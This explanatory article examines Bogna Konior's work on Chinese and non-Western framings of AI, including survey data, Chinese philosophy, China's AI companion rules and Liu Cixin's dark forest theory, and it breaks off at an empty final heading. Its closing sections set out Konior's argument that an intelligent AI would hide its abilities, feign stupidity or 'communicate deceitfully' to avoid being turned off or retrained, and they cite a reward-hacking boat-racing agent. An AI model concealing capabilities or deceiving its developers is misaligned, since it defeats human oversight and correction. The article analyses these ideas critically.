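# Bogna Konior on Non-Western and Chinese Framings of Machine Intelligence

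## Konior's writings and the anthology on China and AI

Bogna Konior is a Polish media theorist who writes about artificial intelligence (AI), the internet, and how people in different parts of the world think about both. She often writes about the framing of AI, meaning the assumptions, stories and words people use to decide what AI is and what to hope or fear from it. English-language discussion of AI and its dangers relies heavily on British and American thought experiments. Konior argues that these reflect assumptions of their time and place, and she looks to China and Eastern Europe for alternatives.

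Konior is Assistant Professor of Media Theory at NYU Shanghai and works at its research centre on AI and culture. According to her NYU Shanghai page, her current book projects approach technology through the intellectual traditions of China and Eastern Europe, particularly Poland and Ukraine.

Three of Konior's works have nearly the same title. The earliest is a March 2020 pamphlet, *The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*. It takes an idea from the Chinese science-fiction novelist Liu Cixin, that intelligent civilisations hide because being noticed is deadly, and applies it to online life. A 140-page book of the same name, from Polity Press, extends the idea to AI. "The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence" is a separate essay, in which Konior asks why an intelligent computer would let humans know that it was intelligent.

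Bibliographies give two years for the Polity book, though there is only one edition. Wiley's catalogue dates the hardcover to November 2025, but its copyright date is 2026. According to NYU Shanghai's notice, Polity released the book in Europe first and scheduled the American release for February 2026, and translations into Chinese, Greek, Spanish, Italian and German were under way.

Konior has also written two essays on *Summa Technologiae*, a treatise on the future of technology by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem. "Automatic Gnosis" (2022) appeared in an Oxford University Press collection on how different countries imagine intelligent machines, and "Existential Technologies" (2025) appeared in the journal *Antikythera*. She wrote both alone, but her work most directly relevant to China was a collaboration.

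### An anthology arranged by Chinese words

*Machine Decision Is Not Final* (2025) is a 408-page collection of essays, fiction and conversation on China and AI, published by Urbanomic. Konior edited it with Anna Greenspan, Benjamin Bratton and Amy Ireland. According to NYU Shanghai's notice of the anthology, Greenspan, a scholar of urban futures and emerging media, directs the NYU Shanghai centre where Konior works, and Bratton is a former visiting professor at the university. Urbanomic dates the book's publication to September 2025, while the bookseller Schweitzer lists the e-book under March 2026.

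The editors decline to distil a single "Chinese" philosophy of AI, or to decide which school of thought best captures China's past or future. They claim that nobody can follow the development of machine intelligence across the planet from "a single geographical perspective". They call this "both simple and obvious", and on a modest reading it is, since someone who reads only American material about AI will miss much of what people elsewhere build, write and argue about.

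A stronger and more interesting reading is that the ideas of "artificiality" and "intelligence" themselves differ from place to place, so people who seem to be discussing the same machine are partly discussing different things. Urbanomic leans toward this reading when it presents the difficulty of translating the Chinese term for AI as a sign that the difference already exists. But the same description also mentions new forms of cognition that no historical culture can account for. If that is right, Chinese tradition is no better a guide to the new machines than Western tradition is, and the reason to read widely is that no single tradition is enough. The two ideas are compatible, though in tension, and the editors do not choose between them.

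Greenspan and Konior are also careful not to present China as the opposite of the West. In the introduction, excerpted in Big Think, they treat some worries about technology as universal, citing hostility to new machines in both early China and nineteenth-century Germany. They concede that the most advanced AI research still happens in the United States and that American technoculture still dominates the popular imagination.

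The anthology has 22 chapters under five Chinese headings, between an introduction and Bratton's afterword, "Apology for Western Theory of AI". The first heading, *rengong* ("humanmade"), and the last, *zhineng* ("intelligence"), together form *rengong zhineng*, the Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The other three are *linggan* ("inspiration"), which contains most of the history, including a chapter on five moments in Chinese cybernetics; *qianliyan* ("clairvoyance"); and Mount Buzhou, a mountain in Chinese myth, whose section leans towards art and fiction.

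Konior is named on the anthology's cover but wrote only three of its pieces: the introduction, with Greenspan; the dark forest essay, alone; and one chapter, "The Governance of Habitability", with Greenspan and Lukáš Likavčan. That chapter is in the clairvoyance section, next to Gabriele de Seta's "Technologies of Clairvoyance". Most of the book's evidence about how Chinese speakers talk about machines comes from other contributors.

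### Words and local use

Shuang Frost's *Translating Chinese AI* (2025) starts from the Chinese term for artificial intelligence, *rengong zhineng*, which came from the Japanese *jinkō chinō* in the mid-twentieth century. She argues that the English "artificial" suggests artifice and something alien to humanity, whereas the Chinese and Japanese terms do not. Their first two characters mean "person" and "work", and the most faithful translation is "humanmade intelligence".

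*Rengong* also means manual labour. During her fieldwork in China, Frost often heard industry experts repeat a pun on this, that AI is all *rengong* and no *zhineng* (all human labour and no intelligence). The joke mocks the many products sold as AI that depend on large numbers of people to label data and process information by hand. Frost thinks it reveals a concept of AI with the human at its centre.

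The pun may be too little evidence for that. The English word "artificial" has a similar history. It comes from the Latin for craft or skill, and an artificial lake is a lake that people made. Chinese uses *rengong* in the same everyday way, for artificial lakes and artificial respiration. The joke also exists in English. Amazon advertised Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small online tasks done by people, as "artificial artificial intelligence". Frost's fieldwork does establish that people inside the Chinese industry talk readily about the workers behind the product, and that their language gives them a neat way to do it. Showing whether the word leads anyone to fear AI less would need a different kind of evidence.

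Her other example is stronger because it follows a word as its meaning changes. In English, "black technology" calls up untraceable markets and systems of control. The Chinese *heikeji* has the same literal meaning but overwhelmingly positive associations. Frost traces it to *Full Metal Panic!*, a Japanese light novel (a form of illustrated popular fiction) that Shoji Gatoh published between 1998 and 2011. Gatoh coined the Japanese phrase from the English words to describe machines too advanced for people to understand. Some extend real technology, such as AI, while others are close to magic, such as a device called the "Fairy's Eye". He contrasted them with "high-tech", the best of what already exists. In his usage, black technology had boundless power to create and destroy.

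The Chinese translation, *heikeji*, kept the original term's sense of power but not its sense of dread. It caught on around 2016, the year Google's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol before more than 280 million Chinese viewers. By 2018 the national language commission's annual report had a whole section on the word. The commission explained that *hei* ("black") here refers to technologies that are hard to realise now "but could be realised in the future", and has none of its usual senses, which include "dark", "hidden", "illicit" and "evil".

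A government body's explanation of "black technology" is evidence partly of how people use the term and partly of how the government would like them to use it. The term's hopeful meaning in Chinese also does not prevent people from asking hard questions about such technology. Frost also describes an episode of the popular debate show *Qipashuo* in which contestants had to argue whether society should permit a black technology that let people trade part of their lives for money. Still, the term did lose its menace in passing from Japanese to Chinese, and how speakers used it mattered more than what its parts meant. This is a reason not to put much weight on the characters for artificial intelligence, a term that is almost the same in both languages.

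Xin Wang's *Machine Envy* (2025) describes accounts on the Chinese social media platform Weibo in which a human pretends to be a bot. Users have opened such accounts since about 2018. Some are harmless, such as "cat bots" and a "French literature bot", while others are riskier, such as a "Soviet Jokes bot" and a "Lu Xun bot". Lu Xun (1881–1936) was a fierce critic of imperialism and Confucian conservatism whom the Communist Party honours and whose work features heavily in school textbooks. The account posted his sentences when they fitted the news, so everyone could tell that a person was choosing them. A favourite was his remark that human joys and sorrows are not connected.

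The disguise relies on quoting a writer whom the authorities themselves promote and making the selection look random, so that nobody seems to have meant anything by it. Even so, after several rounds of deletion and revival, the political accounts have largely disappeared. Wang sees in the practice a "machine envy", in which advanced technology offers "an aspirational model of how to be" and is neither servant nor threat.

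A plainer explanation is that people who face censorship use whatever cover they can find, and a bot is good cover because nobody holds it responsible. If so, the Weibo users may have no particular feelings about AI. Wang's description supports this explanation about as well as it supports envy, since she presents the gesture as a sign of resignation about how little freedom people have to act under mass surveillance.

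Examples like these can show which meanings are available in a culture. A Chinese speaker can use "black technology" as praise, or find safety in playing a machine, and be understood at once. An English reader who assumed that such phrases and gestures mean the same everywhere would misread them. But surveys are needed to find out how many people share an attitude, and the examples cannot show that a word or a joke produced it. The contributors chose them because they were striking, and someone else could collect equally striking examples of Chinese anxieties about AI.

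### The survey gap

Greenspan and Konior mention studies that place China high on acceptance of robots and low on fear of AI. They add, in the introduction that Big Think excerpted, that attitudes inside and outside China are "ambivalent and contradictory". The most recent figures support both remarks.

The polling company Ipsos runs an annual survey called the AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos asks respondents whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Malay Mail (2026) reported that 85 per cent of respondents in China said they do, compared with 38 per cent in the United States.

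| Place | More benefits than drawbacks, 2026 |
|---|---|
| China | 85% |
| Malaysia | 70% |
| Average of all countries | 55% |
| Western Europe | 44% |
| United States | 38% |

A difference of 47 points is much too large to be due to chance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the 2025 wave surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries, or about 770 per country on average. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of three or four points. The list of countries changes from year to year, so global averages from different waves are not strictly comparable, but this does not affect a comparison of two countries within one wave.

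Bias is the more serious worry. The AI Monitor is an online poll, and online panels in China overrepresent people who live in cities, have more schooling and use digital services daily. These people are the most likely to have gained from AI products. If the panel accurately represented only half of Chinese adults, and nobody in the other half thought the benefits were greater, the national figure would be 42.5 per cent, still above the American one. The bias could therefore narrow the gap a great deal, but it seems unlikely to close it.

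Some respondents may also have censored themselves. The Chinese government has made leadership in AI a national goal, and approval may seem the safer answer to someone unsure who will read it. Wang's Weibo accounts are evidence that some Chinese internet users guard what they say about politics in public, but a survey question about products is much less dangerous. For the true figure to be 38 per cent rather than 85, more than half of those who approved would have to be hiding another view.

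The two distortions may combine. If the panel represented 70 per cent of adults, only half of the rest approved, and a fifth of all approving answers were insincere, the true figure would be about 60 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that the direction of the difference in the poll is probably right and its size is probably exaggerated.

Ipsos asked people to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and someone can see more benefits and still be frightened. In *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, its summary of the survey, Ipsos reports that excitement and nervousness are now almost equally common across the 32 countries, and that the same people often feel both. In a 2025 survey, the Pew Research Center asked nationally representative samples in 25 countries about concern and excitement instead, and found more concern than excitement. This is compatible with Ipsos's finding that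 an average of 55 per cent see more benefits than drawbacks, because the questions were different.

The Ipsos item also concerns AI products and services, the kind people use on a phone or in an office. It does not cover machines that might escape human control, the subject of the Western stories of AI risk that Konior criticises. A Chinese respondent could welcome a translation app and still dread superintelligence, and an American could distrust chatbots at work without having thought about extinction.

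The Chinese figure fits a wider pattern. Ipsos finds that people in Asia and Latin America are on average more likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, while Europeans and North Americans are more likely to be nervous about it. China is at the hopeful end, but Chinese tradition alone would not explain the similar optimism in Latin America.

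## What Chinese philosophy offers, and whether it explains attitudes to AI

Commentators often cite China's philosophical traditions to explain why the country seems so hopeful about AI. Greenspan and Konior review these traditions in their introduction to the anthology, which Big Think excerpted, and find support for both suspicion of AI and enthusiasm about it.

The suspicion goes back to early Daoism, which teaches people to live in accord with the Way (*dao*), the process underlying all things. The *Zhuangzi*, one of its founding texts, warns against "clever machines". In one passage, a disciple of Confucius meets an old gardener who waters his plot by carrying a jar up from a well, and tells him about a lever that could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener already knows about it and would be ashamed to use it. He explains that people who have machines come to have machine worries,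 and then machine hearts. He objects to what using the lever would do to him, which is very different from fearing that a machine will escape human control.

The other side's favourite image comes from the same book. Cook Ding carves an ox without effort because he has learned to follow the hollows and openings of its body, and readers take him as a model of *wuwei*, or effortless action. Greenspan and Konior suggest that *wuwei* is "arguably aligned" with bottom-up machine learning, in which a system picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules written by programmers. The likeness is real but limited. Training changes a model's internal numbers step by step in whichever direction reduces its errors, which resembles feeling for the gap between the joints. But the people running the training decide what counts as an error, and they put the model through an enormous number of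 corrections. A critic of AI could equally cite Cook Ding as an example of the bodily skill that computers lack.

Other schools were friendlier to technology from the start. The Mohists, rivals of the early Confucians, sided with artisans and rejected the Confucian ideal of transmitting old wisdom without creating anything new. Shen Kuo (1031–1095), a Neo-Confucian who recorded discoveries in physics, mathematics and medicine, saw no contradiction between technology and Confucius's teachings. Buddhists were among the first to adopt printing, and some now use smartphone rituals and robot monks.

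Greenspan and Konior also mention the idea, from Mahayana Buddhism, that even non-sentient things have Buddha Nature, the capacity for awakening. If everything has Buddha Nature, a chatbot has it for the same reason a desk does. So although the doctrine seems to make room for artificial minds, it offers little insight into intelligent machines in particular.

The Confucian argument comes from two contemporary philosophers, Li Chenyang and Yao Zhongqiu. In the ethic of "graded love", people owe most to their families, less to strangers, and something even to animals and things. Li and Yao argue that AIs could join the creatures with which people have friendly, mutually beneficial relationships. That gives AI a place in the moral order, though presumably a distant one, and people can be friendly with AI and still monitor it.

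Chinese philosophical traditions are too large and divided to predict attitudes to AI. Someone who already knows that a country likes AI can find passages that favour it, but if surveys had shown dislike, they could have explained that equally well with the Zhuangzi's story of a gardener who refuses to use a machine to draw water.

### Two arguments about control

Two chapters of the anthology instead use Chinese thought as another way of thinking about who or what should control a machine. Greenspan's chapter begins with Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", an enchanted broom fetches water until it floods the house. In the horror story "The Monkey's Paw",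 a family wishes for money and receives it as an insurance payment for their son's death.

In a 2023 draft of the chapter, Greenspan places these tales within Abrahamic religion (which includes Judaism, Christianity and Islam). In that tradition, knowledge is tied to disobedience from the moment Adam and Eve eat the forbidden fruit, so how to balance intelligence against control remains a constant worry. She asks what AI ethics would look like if it started from another cosmology. In the book version, titled *Cultivating Intelligence*, she also connects Wiener's fear to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Making a machine more intelligent would therefore not by itself give it better goals.

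The religious origin of the stories is doubtful. Goethe took his plot from Lucian, a pagan Greek satirist of the second century, who set it in Egypt, and in "The Monkey's Paw" an Indian fakir casts the spell. Even if both tales came from Genesis, the problem they describe would not be limited to one culture. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program learned to circle indefinitely in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. Programmers from any tradition who set that reward would risk the same result.

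Greenspan's question may still matter for how people respond to the problem. Her alternative starting point is Mou Zongsan (1909–1995), a leading figure in New Confucianism, the modern revival of Confucian philosophy. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mou thought Kant's greatest mistake was to reserve for God the power of knowing reality directly, without the senses. Mou believed that humans have this power too, and that it is essentially moral. His example, borrowed from the ancient Confucian Mencius, is the alarm people feel at once when they see a child about to fall down a well. He thought ordinary knowledge, of separate objects with positions and causes, arises when the mind restricts itself, which he called "self-negation".

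In the abstract for the talk *Mou Zongsan and AI ethics* (2024), Greenspan argues that combining media theory with New Confucian thought can "deepen and enrich" thinking about AI ethics. Mou's philosophy suggests a reply to Bostrom, whose thesis treats intelligence as skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. If the highest kind of knowing is already moral, a machine that could calculate anything but felt no alarm for the child would lack the highest part of intelligence, and its makers would have to cultivate it as well as restrain it.

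Bostrom could accept all this and use another word for the machine's skill, which would be just as dangerous. Mou may even give people more reason to worry, because nothing in his account suggests that a computer would have moral intuition, and Wiener was afraid of a mind that only calculates. Mou's critics also complain that he presented his main metaphysical beliefs as facts with little argument, so he is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts that humans have moral intuition.

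Vincent Garton's chapter on the state, *Automaticity and the Mystery of State*, opens with Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* (1651) describes the state as an "Artificiall Man", with officials for joints, laws for nerves and a will of its own. Garton takes this literally, as the construction of an artificial intelligence. In his 2023 draft he adds that Hobbes's state only simulates such an intelligence, and needs the idea of a sovereign to sustain the simulation. A machine that could truly reason for itself would make the simulation real and abolish human sovereignty.

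Garton finds an alternative in the *Han Feizi*, a Chinese classic of political thought from the third century BC. It describes a world as harsh as Hobbes's, full of ambitious people whom only force can restrain, but with no separate sovereign will behind the law. The ruler starts a system of rewards and punishments, people come to "spontaneously do what is needed", and the ruler's function is no longer distinct from the working of the system. Garton then suggests that law itself could be identified with AI, as a program with no centre.

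The *Han Feizi* itself is less tidy than Garton's account of it. Much of it advises rulers on how to keep power, such as by keeping control of the "two handles" of punishment and favour and hiding their wishes from their ministers. A ruler who does this is still ruling, even if nobody can see him. Garton acknowledges in a note that parts of the text contradict each other politically, though he thinks they share a theory. His contrast with Hobbes shows that political thinkers have treated automatic government as a goal, but not that it would be safe. A system of rewards that runs by itself has the same fault as the enchanted broom, because nobody is in a position to correct it.

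### From old texts to present attitudes

In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Bing Song, director of the Berggruen Institute China Center, argues that Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism help explain why China has seen less panic about AI than the West. These traditions do not place humans above the rest of nature, she says, so a more capable being is less of an insult. Daoist stories are full of immortals, and AI could be "just another form of super-being". The *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, teaches that constant change is normal, which makes an uncertain future easier to accept. All three traditions also stress self-cultivation, and many Chinese philosophers conclude that humans must improve themselves before they can build a moral machine.

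Song acknowledges evidence that does not fit her account. Confucian scholars seem to her the most alarmed by AI, because robots that care for the old threaten the family duties central to their ethics. She also grants that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China. Respect for natural ways of life can also be a reason to oppose AI, and she reports that many Chinese philosophers want it guided and sometimes suppressed.

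Konior's most damaging concession is that many of these philosophers do not expect machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence. If they think the danger isn't real, they don't need Daoism to stay calm about it. Their calm would depend on that forecast and could vanish as machines improved.

The Ipsos poll also measured the opinions of ordinary internet users, and Song offers no evidence that they got those opinions from the *I Ching*. Researchers could test the connection by checking whether practising Buddhists and Daoists in China worry less about AI than their neighbours do, or by comparing China with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which share much of the same inheritance but have different governments and economies.

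Greenspan and Konior point out that Song draws on schools "whose early practitioners often rebuked machines". They also warn that claims of a natural sympathy between AI and Chinese philosophy can serve business and national interests. A company selling robots, or a government that wants its people to accept them, benefits from the idea that acceptance is an ancient national trait. The claim could still be true, but those who benefit from it have a reason to repeat it whether or not anyone has tested it.

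Yuk Hui, a philosopher who works on both Chinese and Western thought, argues that there can be several kinds of technology, because a culture's technology is bound up with its view of the cosmos and the moral order. He calls this idea "cosmotechnics". In an interview with Nathan Gardels, *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he describes the Chinese kind of technology as a unity of *dao* and *qi* (here meaning "tool"). He says, for example, that modern Western medicine treats the body mechanistically, while traditional Chinese medicine tries to restore its harmony.

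Hui's idea of cosmotechnics fits poorly with Song's explanation. Hui says that China's modernisers have embraced the Western meaning of technology for 150 years, and he counts Chinese 5G and the social credit system as part of one worldwide technological culture. If modernisation has buried the older outlook that deeply, that outlook can hardly explain why Chinese users are relaxed about their phones. Cosmotechnics is something Hui hopes people will recover and develop, and he offers no design for the "Daoist robots" of the title.

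### Konior's explanation

Konior is more sceptical of philosophical explanations for attitudes to AI than most of the people she cites. When an interviewer from The Philosophical Salon suggested in 2026 that Buddhism and Daoism might explain why AI is received more warmly in the East, she replied, "I don't know why there is a difference, but there is a difference". She had looked for an explanation while writing the introduction and found nothing definitive. The interviewer paraphrased her as saying that the religious explanation is a simplification that does not hold up on closer inspection, since people in China also argue about AI's effects on jobs and censorship.

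She finds cosmotechnics attractive but unverified, because computing remains the one universal technological system. Verifying it would require a machine that works differently because its makers saw the cosmos differently. The obvious candidates are the models of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose rise in early 2025 surprised the West, as Bratton recalls in the anthology's afterword, *Apology for Western Theory of AI*. They were cheaper and more open than many American models, but they used the same basic design, the transformer, which Google researchers had introduced in 2017.

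Konior thinks the United States and Western Europe are the unusual cases, because a long tradition of anti-corporate politics has shaped how people there receive AI, and they can no longer see the technology apart from the companies that sell it. She bases this partly on her experience of living in China and Ukraine. Her explanation fits the optimism in Latin America better than Daoism does.

But Latin America is also the main difficulty for Konior's explanation. Hostility to foreign corporations has been a powerful force in its politics for more than a century, so by her reasoning it should be among the regions most suspicious of AI. She could answer that this hostility matters only where people have extended it to digital technology, but she would then need evidence of how and where that happened.

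Her account also explains only some Western fears. It fits anger about copyright, working conditions and the power of a few firms, but it does much less to explain Bostrom's argument about intelligence and goals, which would apply whether or not a company built the machine. And distrust of companies need not distort anyone's view of AI. If a handful of companies decide what the most powerful systems do, it is reasonable to consider their motives when judging AI.

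### Chinese worries in 2025 and 2026

Any claim that the Chinese are at ease with machines must also account for recent Chinese policy. China's first rules specifically for AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction", as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports, but not customer service, work tools or education. Platforms must detect distress, step in during a crisis, and remind users to take stock after more than two hours of continuous use. Providers may not aim to replace social contact or control users psychologically, according to HKCNA's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), and they must tell people they are talking to an AI.

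The concern is partly about children. Xinhua cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors by the China Youth and Children Research Center, in which more than 20 per cent said they "only wanted to chat with AI" and not with real people. The rules ban platforms from offering minors virtual intimate relationships. Rzeczpospolita's *Chiny zakazują AI uzależniania użytkowników* (2026) reports that three large general chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, switched off their personalised characters, and that one companion app shut down.

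These worries resemble the gardener's more than Wiener's, since they concern what a machine does to the person using it, but the resemblance does not make them Daoist. The Polish newspaper quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks the state may also see AI partners as a threat to its efforts to raise the birth rate. In 2025 China recorded its fewest births since the founding of the People's Republic. The rules also involve political control, since the list of banned content in Guo (2026), *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, begins with material that endangers national security or incites people to overthrow the socialist system.

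Guo notes that the same rules also encourage providers to expand into childcare and companionship for the elderly, the uses that trouble Song's Confucian scholars. The government treats AI companions as a promising industry that needs limits, and one could not have predicted that combination from any single school of Chinese philosophy.

Some prominent Chinese scientists share the fear of losing control of AI. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, joined Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers in Shanghai in a statement warning that advanced systems might deceive people and escape their control. That October Yao also signed an international call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Scientists who work in international networks are not typical of the Chinese public and may have taken up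 the Western framing along with the research, but Yao's background evidently did not prevent him from finding that framing convincing.

China's leader now also speaks of keeping AI under control. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described what the leaders had agreed more narrowly. He said that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

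A government can easily agree to a sentence in a diplomatic summary, and this one leaves open which humans would be in control. In China, the Communist Party would expect to be among them. Sounding responsible also suited Beijing on a day when Trump was rejecting global regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. So the statement is weak evidence that Chinese officials worry seriously about superintelligence. It is better evidence against a purely Abrahamic origin for the concern with control, because an officially atheist government has adopted that concern as policy, whether it developed the idea itself or borrowed it. Human control is also the opposite of the self-running order that Garton draws from the *Han Feizi*.

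Official caution may help explain public optimism. People who expect the state to restrain AI companies have less reason to fear their products, whether or not the *Zhuangzi* has shaped their views. A survey could test this by asking the same respondents about their trust in regulators and their hopes for AI, although in China the answers about regulators would be harder to take at face value than the answers about AI.

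## Liu Cixin's dark forest and the idea that intelligent machines would hide

Konior's own chapter of the anthology starts with a living novelist, Liu Cixin, rather than with ancient philosophy. Liu, a computer engineer, published the trilogy *Remembrance of Earth's Past* between 2006 and 2010. Its second volume, *The Dark Forest* (2008), offers an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody on Earth has found a sign of intelligent life elsewhere when the universe is so old and large that such life ought to be common. Liu's answer is that intelligent life is common but keeps quiet.

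### Hide or strike first

Liu's characters reach this conclusion from two axioms and two further ideas:

1. Survival is the first need of every civilisation.
2. Civilisations keep growing, but the amount of matter in the universe stays the same, so sooner or later they compete for it.
3. No civilisation can verify another's good will. A hostile one would send the same friendly message as a friendly one, and even two friendly ones cannot be sure that each trusts the other. Liu calls this the "chain of suspicion".
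4. Technology can leap ahead in less time than a message takes to travel between stars, so a weak neighbour may soon be a dangerous one. Liu calls this the "technological explosion".

If all this is true, it is dangerous to let strangers know that you exist or to let them survive. The prudent course is to hide, and to destroy anyone you find before they find you. The theory's image comes from a passage, which Big Think reprints from Konior's book, where humanity is "a stupid child" who has lit a bonfire in the forest and stands beside it shouting.

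Liu had explored the idea on a computer in the early 1990s. He wrote a program that reduced each civilisation to a point, put 350,000 of them within a radius of 100,000 light years, and ran it for hours on a 286, an early personal computer. Konior writes in her book that the simulation "showed that mortal conflict between alien civilizations is unavoidable". But a simulation only works out the consequences of rules its programmer chose. Konior's source, an article in the magazine *Peregrine*, called the program's conclusion "somewhat naïve". Konior quoted those words in a note to her 2020 pamphlet, but the book has an ellipsis in their place.

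### What the argument depends on

The following calculation, which is not Konior's, illustrates why silence is attractive. Suppose that silence is worth 0, contact with a friendly stranger gains 10, and contact with a hostile one loses 1,000. If the chance of hostility is *p*, contact is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent. If the loss is a million, *p* has to be below about one in 100,000. Silence can therefore be the better choice even when nearly every stranger is friendly, though the calculation gives no one a reason to attack.

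Changkun Ou, in *Dark Forest Theory* (2026), proves that the two halves of Liu's conclusion need different support. The novel's two axioms are not enough for either. Two civilisations could put survival first, share a finite universe and still live in peace if they could check each other's intentions, if some authority enforced treaties, if defence were much easier than attack, or if they could talk quickly and often enough for cooperation to be worthwhile. Ou therefore adds conditions that rule out these cases and assumes that a technological explosion is possible. The proofs don't use the axiom about finite matter, though it seems to drive the story.

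The argument for silence then requires only that some hostile civilisations exist, that broadcasting makes a civilisation easier to find, and that the harm of extinction far outweighs any benefit of contact.

Striking first is only sometimes safer than waiting. Ou considers two civilisations that have found each other, where any strike destroys its target with probability *q*. A failed strike reveals the attacker, and the target strikes back with the same chance of success. If the other side strikes with probability *r*, waiting brings destruction with probability *r* × *q*, and attacking brings it with probability (1 − *q*) × *q*. Leaving aside the cost of the weapon, attacking is safer only when *r* is greater than 1 − *q*. That threshold is 10 per cent if strikes succeed nine times in ten, and 70 per cent if they succeed three times in ten.

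The chain of suspicion does not remove this threshold. If civilisations are otherwise alike, and the chance of meeting one that would attack regardless is below the threshold, the others have no reason to attack, and each can work out that the same is true of the rest. Fear grows without limit only under special assumptions about how readily different civilisations would attack.

In one of Ou's simulations, civilisations grew at different rates and followed these rules. Those that were not inherently hostile attacked 68 per cent of the civilisations they found that were at least five times smaller, but only 1 per cent of their equals. So civilisations could attack without malice, but this required a large gap in power and a weapon that took few resources to use.

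A strike can also attract attention. In *First Attack, Final Offensive*, Dam (2026) examined sixteen treatments of the decision to strike and found that ten assume every player knows who else is there. Dam's model allows for unseen parties that might attack, help or intervene. Even against a neighbour known to be an aggressor, striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice over a short horizon only if the chance that such a party acts is at most 44.5 per cent. Over two hundred steps, that limit falls to about 4 per cent.

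Konior makes the theory sound more inevitable than this. In the 2020 pamphlet, she says the theory only generalises the laws of physics, because systems tend towards disorder, complex societies produce more of it, and war is one way to discharge it. But physics does not determine whether a society uses up energy by fighting or by heating its houses, and the peaceful cases Ou describes break no physical law. This matters less for her argument about AI, which relies mainly on silence, the half of Liu's conclusion that needs weaker assumptions.

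### A machine that keeps quiet

Konior takes another idea from the trilogy in her chapter *The Dark Forest Theory of Intelligence*, which suggests that the measure of human intelligence may be the gap between thought and communication, where people decide what to disclose. Liu's invading aliens have no such gap because their brains display their thoughts, and they are surprised to learn that humans can think one thing and say another. Humanity exploits this by appointing four "Wallfacers", who make defence plans and explain them to nobody, because the aliens can intercept every message.

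Konior argues that famous thought experiments about AI treat computers like these aliens. In Alan Turing's imitation game (1950), an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a man who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages so well that people outside think he understands them. In the extract that Urbanomic published in 2023, Konior writes that people in both experiments take the computer's answers as the best it can do. But if intelligence includes concealment, "having it is hiding it", and the question becomes why an intelligent computer would communicate its intelligence at all. The extract calls these thought experiments American. *What we do in the shadows*, by Frisch, Leung and Loewith, quotes a later version that uses "Anglo-American", which is more accurate because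 Turing was British.

This is a little unfair to Turing. Porcino (2026) explains in *Reading Turing in 2026* that the game tests whether a machine's responses can lead an interrogator to a particular judgement. The machine has to pass for a person, and Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because perfect answers would give it away. It would be hiding an ability, but because someone programmed it to win the game, whereas Konior imagines a machine that would fail the test on purpose, for its own reasons. Searle does not fully trust the performance either, but he thinks it may suggest more understanding than there is, while Konior thinks it may suggest less.

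The machine would hide because of the people around it. Anything they write online about AI can become training data, so a machine could learn that many of them fear it. In *Conversations on lifestyle*, an exchange between Konior and the Canadian media theorist David Cecchetto, she asks what a superintelligent AI would do if people were already tweeting about turning it off. In her book, she answers that it would "either labor for its goals in silence, or communicate deceitfully", a line the astrobiologist Catherine Maggiori quotes in *A review of The Dark Forest Theory of the Internet*. Konior thinks it would do this whether or not it shared human values.

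Konior finds a precedent in Lem. According to The Philosophical Salon, Lem imagined a machine that plays dumb to avoid trouble, a natural idea for someone writing under a Soviet-backed regime, where speaking one's mind was rarely wise. The description fits his comic novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which some computers feign stupidity so that people will leave them in peace. These computers are avoiding work and don't particularly fear death. To have reason to hide its intelligence, a machine would therefore need only something it would rather be doing and a way to get out of its task.

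Liu's argument depends on several conditions that change when it is applied to machines instead of aliens. His civilisations are light years apart, whereas developers can question a model millions of times, copy it, alter it and examine its internal workings. Developers can therefore check far more about a model than Liu's civilisations can about each other. They also know where the model is, so it could hide only its abilities and intentions.

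Silence also poses a risk to a machine that it does not pose to an alien. Companies build AI to be useful, and they replace or retrain models that perform badly. A machine that acted stupid to avoid this might bring it about. Often its safest course would be to seem helpful and harmless, which means talking a great deal. Konior's phrase "communicate deceitfully" allows for this, but such a machine would be hiding its aims while working among people, whereas a civilisation in the dark forest hides its existence.

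Liu thought that humans could settle suspicion by talking, within "a level or two". Konior calls this optimistic because it assumes that people tell the truth. Relations between people and AI seem to fall between the two cases, because a model's assurances may be worthless but developers have other ways to learn about the model.

### Objections and replies

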